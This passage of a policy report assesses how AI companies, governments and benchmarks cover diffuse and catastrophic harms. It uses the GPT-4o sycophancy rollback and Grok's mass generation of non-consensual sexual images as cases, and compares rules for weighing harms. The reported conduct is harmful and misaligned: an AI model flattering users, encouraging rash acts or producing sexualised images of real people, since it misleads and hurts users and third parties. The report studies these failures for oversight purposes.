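A harm can pass one of the first three steps and fail another. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic found severe potential for "disempowerment", such as distorting a user's beliefs, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The company has measured this harm, but none of the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy depends on the result.

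The next table applies the three tests to OpenAI, using its Preparedness Framework, its Frontier Governance Framework and the tests it publishes.

| Harm | Do the two frameworks name it? | Does OpenAI measure it? | Could a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, with tests of ability | Yes |
| Influence operations | Yes, in the newer framework | Mostly after release | No clear rule |
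| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | No | Yes, since 2025 | Possibly, through standard release tests |
| Discrimination | No | Sometimes | No rule in either framework |
| Environmental harm | No | Rarely in public | No rule in either framework |

The choice of list also affects the result. Harm A could go under false information, unreliable AI or overreliance, so an auditor who counted every match would count it three times. Harm B would go under weapons and cyberattacks, a category so broad that a company that mentions only cheaper malware gets the same tick as one that plans for an engineered pandemic.

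### What company policies leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve company policies on 65 criteria in 2025. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Nine of the twelve companies covered only two to four kinds of risk, and just three scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out. No company scored above 10% for its process to find new kinds of risk.

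Readers can learn little about diffuse harm from these scores, because the researchers looked for only four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company could cover all four without mentioning discrimination or electricity use. The study shows that company policies can omit extreme risks too. Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them too immature.

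*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 policies, laws and declarations on a broader list of 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for rules with enforcement. Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic risks, and Google DeepMind's averaged 2.3 and 0 on the same two categories. The EU AI Act scored only 1.3 on alignment and control. One person did all the scoring, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 2.3 and 0 is hard to explain by that person's judgement alone.

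Dependence on AI gets especially little attention. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the technical documents of seven leading AI developers from 2022 to 2025 for words related to various harms. It found that toxicity and discrimination were concerns from the start, while addiction and loss of skills rarely came up. Academic researchers had similar priorities. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, only 10 dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some papers, but it would have to have missed hundreds to change this conclusion.

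Outside auditors may not fill these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent checks on leading developers but deliberately leaves out structural risks, such as a gradual loss of skills across society. An auditor who followed it could confirm that a company keeps its promises about weapons without examining harms that the company made no promises about.

Many AI companies do acknowledge discrimination as a risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked the annual reports and other public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies against the MIT list. Among the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Safety policies show the reverse pattern. Google and Meta are in both groups, so a company can seem to neglect different harms depending on which of its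 documents someone reads.

The sample covers only listed companies, so it omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private when the researchers drew it in December 2025. Acknowledging a risk also requires little of a company. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to tell which risk a measure addressed. Only 3% acknowledged inequality and unemployment, and 6% acknowledged overreliance.

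Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' documents with the views of 272 experts on how severe each risk was likely to be by 2030, and found no clear relationship. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the concentration of power or a race between developers, although the experts put both among the five most severe risks.

### Gaps in government documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studies 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never became law. Its data come from the project behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses an AI model to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents. A document has "good coverage" of a risk if it sets out specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

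| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Misaligned AI | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 |

The federal government's documents rarely mention some catastrophic risks and some smaller, more common harms. Misaligned AI and environmental harm each appear in 38 documents, fewer than 6% of the total. Discrimination appears less often than dangerous capabilities, but more of the documents that mention it go into detail.

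Fraud appears in 160 documents, but only a fifth of those also mention finance, where experts considered companies extremely vulnerable to it. The counts for fraud and weapons may be unreliable because the definitions of these two risks are swapped in the study's appendix. If the AI model used the same text, it may have counted one as the other.

Fewer studies have checked which harms impact assessments leave out, so the evidence comes mostly from the questions they contain. Neither Canada's questionnaire nor Article 27 of the EU AI Act directs organisations to consider whether the underlying model could escape human control. This omission is reasonable for a department buying software to process benefit claims, as long as someone else assesses the model.

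### What benchmarks test

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU Code of Practice tells developers to consider. They first checked the model's sorting against expert judgements on 597 questions and found good agreement.

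| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Making up false information | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of weapons of mass destruction | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |

There are thousands of times as many questions on discrimination, which safety policies tend to leave out, as on weapons. But about 96% of the bias questions come from one benchmark, BBQ, which covers nine characteristics such as race and gender, mostly from a Western point of view. Most of the questions on false information come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the AI model often classified a wrong answer to these as making something up. Such questions would do little to detect Harm A, because a model can pass a history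 exam and still misread a table of bank charges.

Prandi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cover 88% of the "harmful manipulation" risk. They reach this figure by counting every question about false information and bias. Questions directly about persuasion or deception make up only 0.3% of the total.

The zeros at the bottom of the table show that popular general benchmarks miss loss of control, but they don't show whether developers test for it in other ways. None of the six benchmarks was designed to test for extreme risks. The researchers' survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but these weren't among the six.

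Specialist tests have since become more common. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and finds that most types of risk now have at least one benchmark devoted mainly to them. Gaps remain within those types. For example, no benchmark tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software summarises a long task to save space.

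Even a benchmark on the right subject may not measure risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 81% of the 210 tested only for risks that researchers had defined in advance.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of harmful request by how often people make that kind of request. In one set of tests, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of harmful requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, about seven times the rate. Sexual requests were also far more common in a sample of real conversations, so the formula gives about 1 failure in 90,000 requests of all kinds for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times.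 (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but that figure doesn't follow from the formula.) The calculation doesn't account for severity, and a single bad answer about self-harm could matter more than all the others.

### What developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looks at what developers publish about seven social effects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The researchers examined 186 reports released with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, and scored each for detail from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a full account).

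Developer reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies 2.64. Some of this gap probably comes from the method. The researchers scored every developer report on all seven effects, but they found outside studies by searching for each effect separately, and a paper found by searching for bias is unlikely to score 0 for bias.

Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, and outsiders published almost nothing on the subject. Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't easily find out what the company's contractors earn or how much electricity a training run used.

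Reuel and colleagues write that reporting on bias and the environment has declined. Their data clearly support this for the environment, where the average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The trend for bias is less clear, because the average was only 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 the next quarter, the highest since early 2023.

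The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said companies run such tests if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies don't report environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their answers suggest that some omissions are deliberate.

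### Comparing the gaps with observed harm

Incident records can help an auditor who has found a gap judge whether it matters. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded AI incidents had risen by 50% in a year. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and about half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices.

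The records are much worse at showing other harms. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident had more than negligible direct environmental damage. AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, but nobody files an incident report because the use is continuous. An auditor who relied on the tracker would wrongly conclude that the gap in environmental coverage was harmless.

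Experts also disagree about how bad an incident was. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers separately rated the severity of ten incidents across ten types of harm. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Complaints can reveal smaller harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a list of harms from Reddit posts and compares it with the MIT list. The Reddit list includes floods of unlabelled AI content and exaggerated claims by AI sellers, which would rarely make the news as incidents. It omits the welfare of AI systems and only partly covers a dangerous race between developers. People complain about what they have noticed, so a harm missing from Reddit could be trivial, invisible or yet to happen.

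### The flattering update and distressed ChatGPT users

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that other policies cover the harms their main safety policies leave out. Two cases test that claim. The first began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people who were angry or about to do something rash.

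OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, but the company later admitted that none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

Users quickly posted examples online. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day, three days after completing the release. It also promised to consider blocking future releases over problems with a model's behaviour. When it explained what went wrong, OpenAI mentioned risks to mental health and the danger of users relying on the model emotionally.

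Dealing with those risks took much longer. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide on April 11, two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone intervening. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, partly by getting around its safeguards.

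In early August, OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks. On the day of the lawsuit, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls at the end of September. In October, it published its estimates of how many users showed signs of distress, and added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. Seven more lawsuits followed in November.

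The Model Spec and the company's usage rules applied here, not the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said that work on some of its new safeguards had begun before the lawsuit, so the case may have sped them up rather than caused them. Even so, nearly six months passed between OpenAI's public warning about mental health in May and the new tests in October. The reversal in April took three days, probably in large part because the problem was more visible. Anyone could post a screenshot of absurd flattery, but conversations with people in distress are private, and outsiders can't easily tell whether ChatGPT made their distress worse.

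OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use also shows that usage rules are a weak way to handle harm when the person harmed by the product is the one who broke the rules.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The second case involves xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and owned the social network X at the time. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit photos with Grok. Many users asked Grok in posts to undress women in other people's photos, and it published the results as replies. Some of the images showed children. According to Gomez and colleagues, Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, a rate that would produce about 160,000 a day.

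xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic images of real people and any sexualisation of children. Its separate safety framework dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it didn't help. The company had also had a warning. In August 2025, a journalist at The Verge found that Grok's video tool would produce topless clips of a famous singer.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, first responded in early January by warning that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On January 9, X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but didn't stop the practice. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photos to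 show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

xAI had a rule and the technical means to enforce it, but it imposed the general block about three weeks after the editing feature appeared, and only after complaints, press coverage and action by several governments. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes produce sexualised images of people even when told that those people hadn't consented.

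The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on January 26, partly to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. A broad law is useful here because the Commission didn't need to show 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and it could consider the images together.

### Would anyone have raised the alarm?

Gomez and colleagues used both cases to test a set of eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One Grok image or one conversation would not have been severe enough to qualify. Both cases qualified only because the criteria allow assessors to group incidents with the same cause. Even when grouped, neither reached the required severity, level 4 of 5, in any single type of harm when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several types of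 harm, but the method had no rule for combining those ratings.

Grouping works less well for a harm that never stops. If a chatbot harms a few of its users every week, an assessor could raise the alarm every week, until people stopped listening, or never raise it at all. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and respond when losses rise above a limit they set in advance.

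Under this approach, a developer might act on Harm A if the share of users losing $150 rose from 2% to 3%. This would catch a faulty update quickly. But the company would treat the original loss of $1.5 billion a year as normal, so somebody would still have to decide whether 2% was acceptable. Harm A is also less visible than either of the two real cases, because no image appears in public and few people would sue over $150.

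### When a gap on paper is misleading

A harm missing from one document may be covered by another. Hung and colleagues note that they studied only documents specifically about AI. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans unfairly can break discrimination laws that never mention AI, and finance and healthcare already have many general rules. Counting only AI documents could therefore make a well-regulated industry look neglected.

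Companies may also do more than they publish. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that a company with good internal practices and a short public policy would score badly. A coverage study would give xAI credit for promising in its framework to share its models' test results, but the researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them.

The ChatGPT and Grok cases have a different bias, because they became famous when something went wrong. If a company's usage policy prevented many smaller harms, no journalist would write about them. The cases show that other policies can fail to deal with smaller harms promptly, but not how often they fail.

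An auditor with access to the company could get closer to an answer by taking a random sample of user complaints, including minor ones, and checking how the company handled each. For Harm A, the auditor would find out who read the complaint about a $150 loss, whether they looked for other users with the same problem, and whether they had the power to get the model corrected.

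## Making and recording the decision

A few senior people usually have the power to correct, restrict or withdraw a model. They have to use the estimates to decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, keep it for internal use or stop work on it. Company policies are fairly clear about who decides but much vaguer about how much risk is too much.

### What the policies require

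OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This could mean making the risk as small as possible, as "minimize" implies, or only small enough, as "sufficiently" implies. Suppose OpenAI could easily cut the yearly chance of Harm B from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and could cut it to 1 in 1 million by refusing most questions about biology. If the risk has to be as small as possible, OpenAI should refuse the questions. But OpenAI probably means that the risk only has to be small enough, in which case it can stop at whatever level its leaders find acceptable. The test's wording doesn't include benefits, though they presumably affect what the leaders accept.

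Google DeepMind says that its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, and that before releasing a model with a critical capability, it reviews the evidence that the risk has fallen to a manageable level. Proportionality supports stronger safeguards for worse harms, but it doesn't determine how much a safeguard may burden users. A filter that greatly inconvenienced millions of people could be proportionate to 100,000 deaths but disproportionate to a 1 in 10,000 chance of them.

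Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must contain a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide on any resulting plans. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

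Anthropic's current policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant releases. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy as rewritten in February 2026 had no check that a model must pass before release, which is too strong for the current version. Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but this is separate from the Risk Report, which it doesn't publish with each model. The full comparison of risks and benefits may therefore come months after the release.

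### How Anthropic compared benefits with risks

The determination in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is two sentences long. Anthropic called the risk from each main threat low, said it might be speeding up other developers, and concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It did not quantify the benefits or the total risk.

Most of the benefits are things Anthropic can do because it is a leading AI company, such as putting extra effort into especially useful applications, making safety practices easy enough for competitors to copy, and telling policymakers what its models can do. Some examples include figures, such as discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and more than 10,000 scientists using certain research tools in 28 days. These figures measure activity, so they can't be used to calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

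Anthropic deliberately counted only benefits beyond those of the AI industry as a whole. This is stricter than counting everything its customers gain, since many could get similar help elsewhere. The company also said the benefits might become "more load-bearing" in its argument if the risks rose.

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026). It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, but it isn't slowing development broadly.

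Anthropic still thinks its models pass the societal cost-benefit test, Webull reported. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarises a longer list of benefits, including the delayed release of Claude Mythos Preview, support for some safety laws, and work on disruption to the labour market. His summary again lists activities without quantifying their benefits. He sees some merit in several of them but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own work is worthwhile.

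Amounts are hard to produce, but Anthropic does estimate probabilities for one of the risks. For an attack with a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19, Mowshowitz reports these ranges:

- a 1–10% chance that a given group tries to develop one
- a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident

Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Ten such groups would produce Anthropic's overall estimates, which run from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Anthropic also writes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that means at least $200 billion, the overall estimates imply expected damage of at least $100 million a year at the low end and at least $40 billion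 at the high end, even for an event no worse than COVID-19.

A company with such a wide range of risk estimates can't calculate a precise net benefit. It could still work out how much of the risk comes from its own models, then say whether it believes the benefits exceed the top of the range. Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but a reader can't compare a rating of "low" with a list of benefits.

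Two outside reviews have tested parts of the argument about risk, but neither tested the claims about benefits. METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the August rating of "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

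### Counting benefits broadly and harms narrowly

In the February report, Anthropic names several diffuse harms, including self-harm, users' delusions, political bias and effects on jobs, but leaves them out of the risk analysis.

Anthropic's criteria for choosing which risks to analyse don't obviously exclude Harm A. Anthropic looks for risks that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and it mentions expected damage, which is more than ten times as large for Harm A as for Harm B. It also prioritises threats that come with little warning, and hardly anyone notices Harm A. But in practice it applies the criteria to a short list of possible catastrophes. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the August report, where many smaller harms from misaligned models don't count towards the risk.

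Small benefits get more attention. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) draws on answers from 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. One user in Colombia described having time to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. The Risk Reports, which are separate documents, also count some benefits to ordinary users, such as those who work for the nonprofits that receive discounts.

A company that counts benefits of any size but only catastrophic harms can approve a product that does more harm than good, as can happen under the test in the FRONTIER Act. Suppose the invented assistant is worth $3 a year to each of its 500 million users, or $1.5 billion in total, before subtracting either harm. It passes easily if the company counts only Harm B, which costs $130 million, but fails if the company counts both harms, which cost $1.63 billion. A company can avoid this problem by using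 the same minimum size for benefits and harms, or no minimum for either.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Marginal risk is the risk one model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Some policies let a developer consider it when deciding whether to go ahead.

Anthropic's clause applies if the company finds that the risk from models like its own is high across the industry and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe any benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

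OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

The trouble with these clauses is that the total risk can disappear from everyone's accounts. Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help someone cause Harm B. With none of the models available, the yearly chance would be 1 in 100,000. With one or more available it is 1 in 10,000, because an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its model would change nothing, yet together the five have added 9 expected deaths a year. (Parfit's torturers could offer much the same defence.)

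The companies' separate effects add up to less than the total here because the models are substitutes, whereas in the earlier example of a society losing resilience they added up to more.

The order of release also matters. The first company to release its model adds all 9 deaths and the other four add none, so a company can justify its release more easily if it waits for a rival to go first. OpenAI partly avoids this by measuring "net new" harms against a fixed 2021 baseline. If the baseline moved with every release, many small increases could add up to a very large risk without any company having to justify more than one of them.

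Even so, the case for considering marginal risk is strong. If four companies won't stop, a fifth saves nobody by withdrawing, and its users lose a product they value. Anthropic adds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Analysts already reason this way about diffuse harms when they don't count people who would have lost $150 anyway.

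The argument is weaker if a company's own work speeds up its rivals, because the company then can't treat all of their risk as risk that would have existed anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that competitors may train on its models' answers, work out its methods, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. It also thinks faster development could reduce some risks, for example by keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, and calls the overall effect hard to analyse.

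A company that is clearly ahead has even less reason to rely on marginal risk, since no rival's model poses the same danger yet. Anthropic has promised that, if it has clear evidence of such a lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

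A sensible compromise is to publish both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic says it will acknowledge significant risks from its models even if they add little to the industry's total, and Mowshowitz credits the August report with covering both. Somebody outside the companies still has to work out the total. In the example, a regulator could require each company to estimate its risk as if the other four models didn't exist. All five would report 9 expected deaths, and the regulator would have to recognise that these were the same 9 deaths rather than add them up to 45.

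### Four decision rules

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant is considering two safeguards. A biology filter would cut the yearly chance of Harm B from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, but it would also refuse legitimate questions, costing users $400 million a year. A checker for financial answers would halve Harm A but slow replies, at a cost of $200 million a year.

Under a **severity threshold alone**, only Harm B is severe enough to count, so the developer adopts the filter and never considers the checker. The threshold doesn't determine how small the chance of Harm B has to become, so the developer needs a further test for that.

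If the developer decides by the sum of expected harm, it rejects the filter because it would spend $400 million to prevent $117 million of expected harm a year. It adopts the checker because that prevents $750 million for $200 million.

A developer can sum the harms but give disasters extra weight, for example by raising the death toll to the power of 1.5. The filter then prevents about $37 billion of weighted harm a year, and both safeguards are worthwhile. The filter is worth its cost at any power above about 1.11, but Harm B doesn't equal Harm A until the power reaches 1.21. Between those powers, a developer could adopt the filter and still consider Harm A the larger problem.

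**Separate limits.** Suppose the developer will accept no more than $1 billion of diffuse harm a year, and no more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Without the safeguards, the assistant exceeds both limits. With both safeguards, it causes $750 million of diffuse harm a year and just meets the limit for disasters, so the developer can release it. To release the assistant, the developer would need the filter even if it cost users $4 billion.

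| Rule | Harm that drives the decision | What the developer needs to know | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold only | Harm B | How bad each harm could plausibly be | Divide a large harm into smaller incidents, or dismiss the worst case as implausible |
| Sum of expected harm | Harm A | The probability, size and cause of every harm, and a value for each death | Choose a low probability for Harm B, or leave unreported losses out of Harm A |
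| Sum with extra weight | Harm A if the power is below 1.21, Harm B if it is above | The same, plus how much extra weight to give disasters | Choose the power after seeing the totals |
| Separate limits | Both, each against its own limit | The yearly diffuse loss, the chance of a disaster, and two acceptable limits | Move a harm into the category with more room, or divide one product into several that each stay under the limits |

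A severity threshold is easy to apply and works well for deciding which risks need urgent study. It is a poor rule for the final decision because it gives the developer no reason to fix Harm A, however little the fix costs. Summing expected harm accounts for costs best, but one bad estimate of Harm B's probability can change the decision.

Separate limits are probably the safest choice for a company that doesn't trust its probabilities. They keep an underestimate of Harm B from hiding Harm A, and a frightening story about Harm B from taking all the company's attention. The company should still calculate the expected sum when it sets the limits, or it may spend vastly more to prevent one expected death than another. It could also use the sum to decide whether to add a cheap safeguard that the limits don't require.

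All four rules are easier to game if the people who want to release the model choose the rule after seeing the estimates. A dated record of the rule, made before testing starts, would at least let a reviewer check whether anyone changed it.

### What a reviewer should find in the record

A useful record lets someone who wasn't involved in the decision repeat the reasoning and find where they disagree. The next table shows what such a record might contain if the developer used the sum of expected harm, adopted the checker and rejected the filter.

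| Entry | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| Unit of counting | All losses and deaths in one year, across all users and incidents |
| Threshold | No minimum loss per person; staff estimate any harm that could total $10 million a year |
| Combination rule | Add expected harms in dollars and adopt a safeguard if it prevents more harm than it causes |
| Weights | $13 million per expected death, no extra weight for disasters, no adjustment for income, and no credit for the banks' gains |
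| Discount rate | None, because the comparison covers a single year |
| Excluded harms and their owner | Loss of trust in good advice: the head of user research, who can delay a release |
| What would reverse the result | The filter becomes worthwhile if Harm B's yearly chance is above about 1 in 2,900 |

Some of these entries look technical, but they record most of the judgement in the decision. If the developer had counted each incident separately, Harm A would have dropped out of the assessment. If it had counted 95% of the money as profit for the banks, the checker would have prevented less than $40 million of net harm and failed the test. Reviewers should be able to see that the developer made these choices, even if they disagree with them.

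Each excluded harm needs a named owner with a budget and some power over releases. Having a usage policy that covers the harm isn't enough. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it had a written rule against flattery but no release test for it. A reviewer could ask the owner which decision they last changed, because an owner who has never changed one may have no real power.

The last entry is often the most informative. The decision to reject the filter reverses if Harm B's yearly chance is above 1 in 2,900, which is within the range of 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 625 given by the earlier chain of steps. The reviewer should therefore send that decision back for more work on the estimate. Someone who checked only the ranking might miss this, because Harm B overtakes Harm A only if its yearly chance is above about 1 in 870. The decision to adopt the checker is much safer, because it would be right even if Harm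 A were only a third of its estimated size.

The record should also list the conditions that have to stay true after the decision, and who checks them. Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. But until April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where it collects human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic issued its February Risk Report while the filters were still not running there. It might have found the gap much sooner if the record had listed "the filters run on all outside traffic" as a condition and named someone who had to test it every month.
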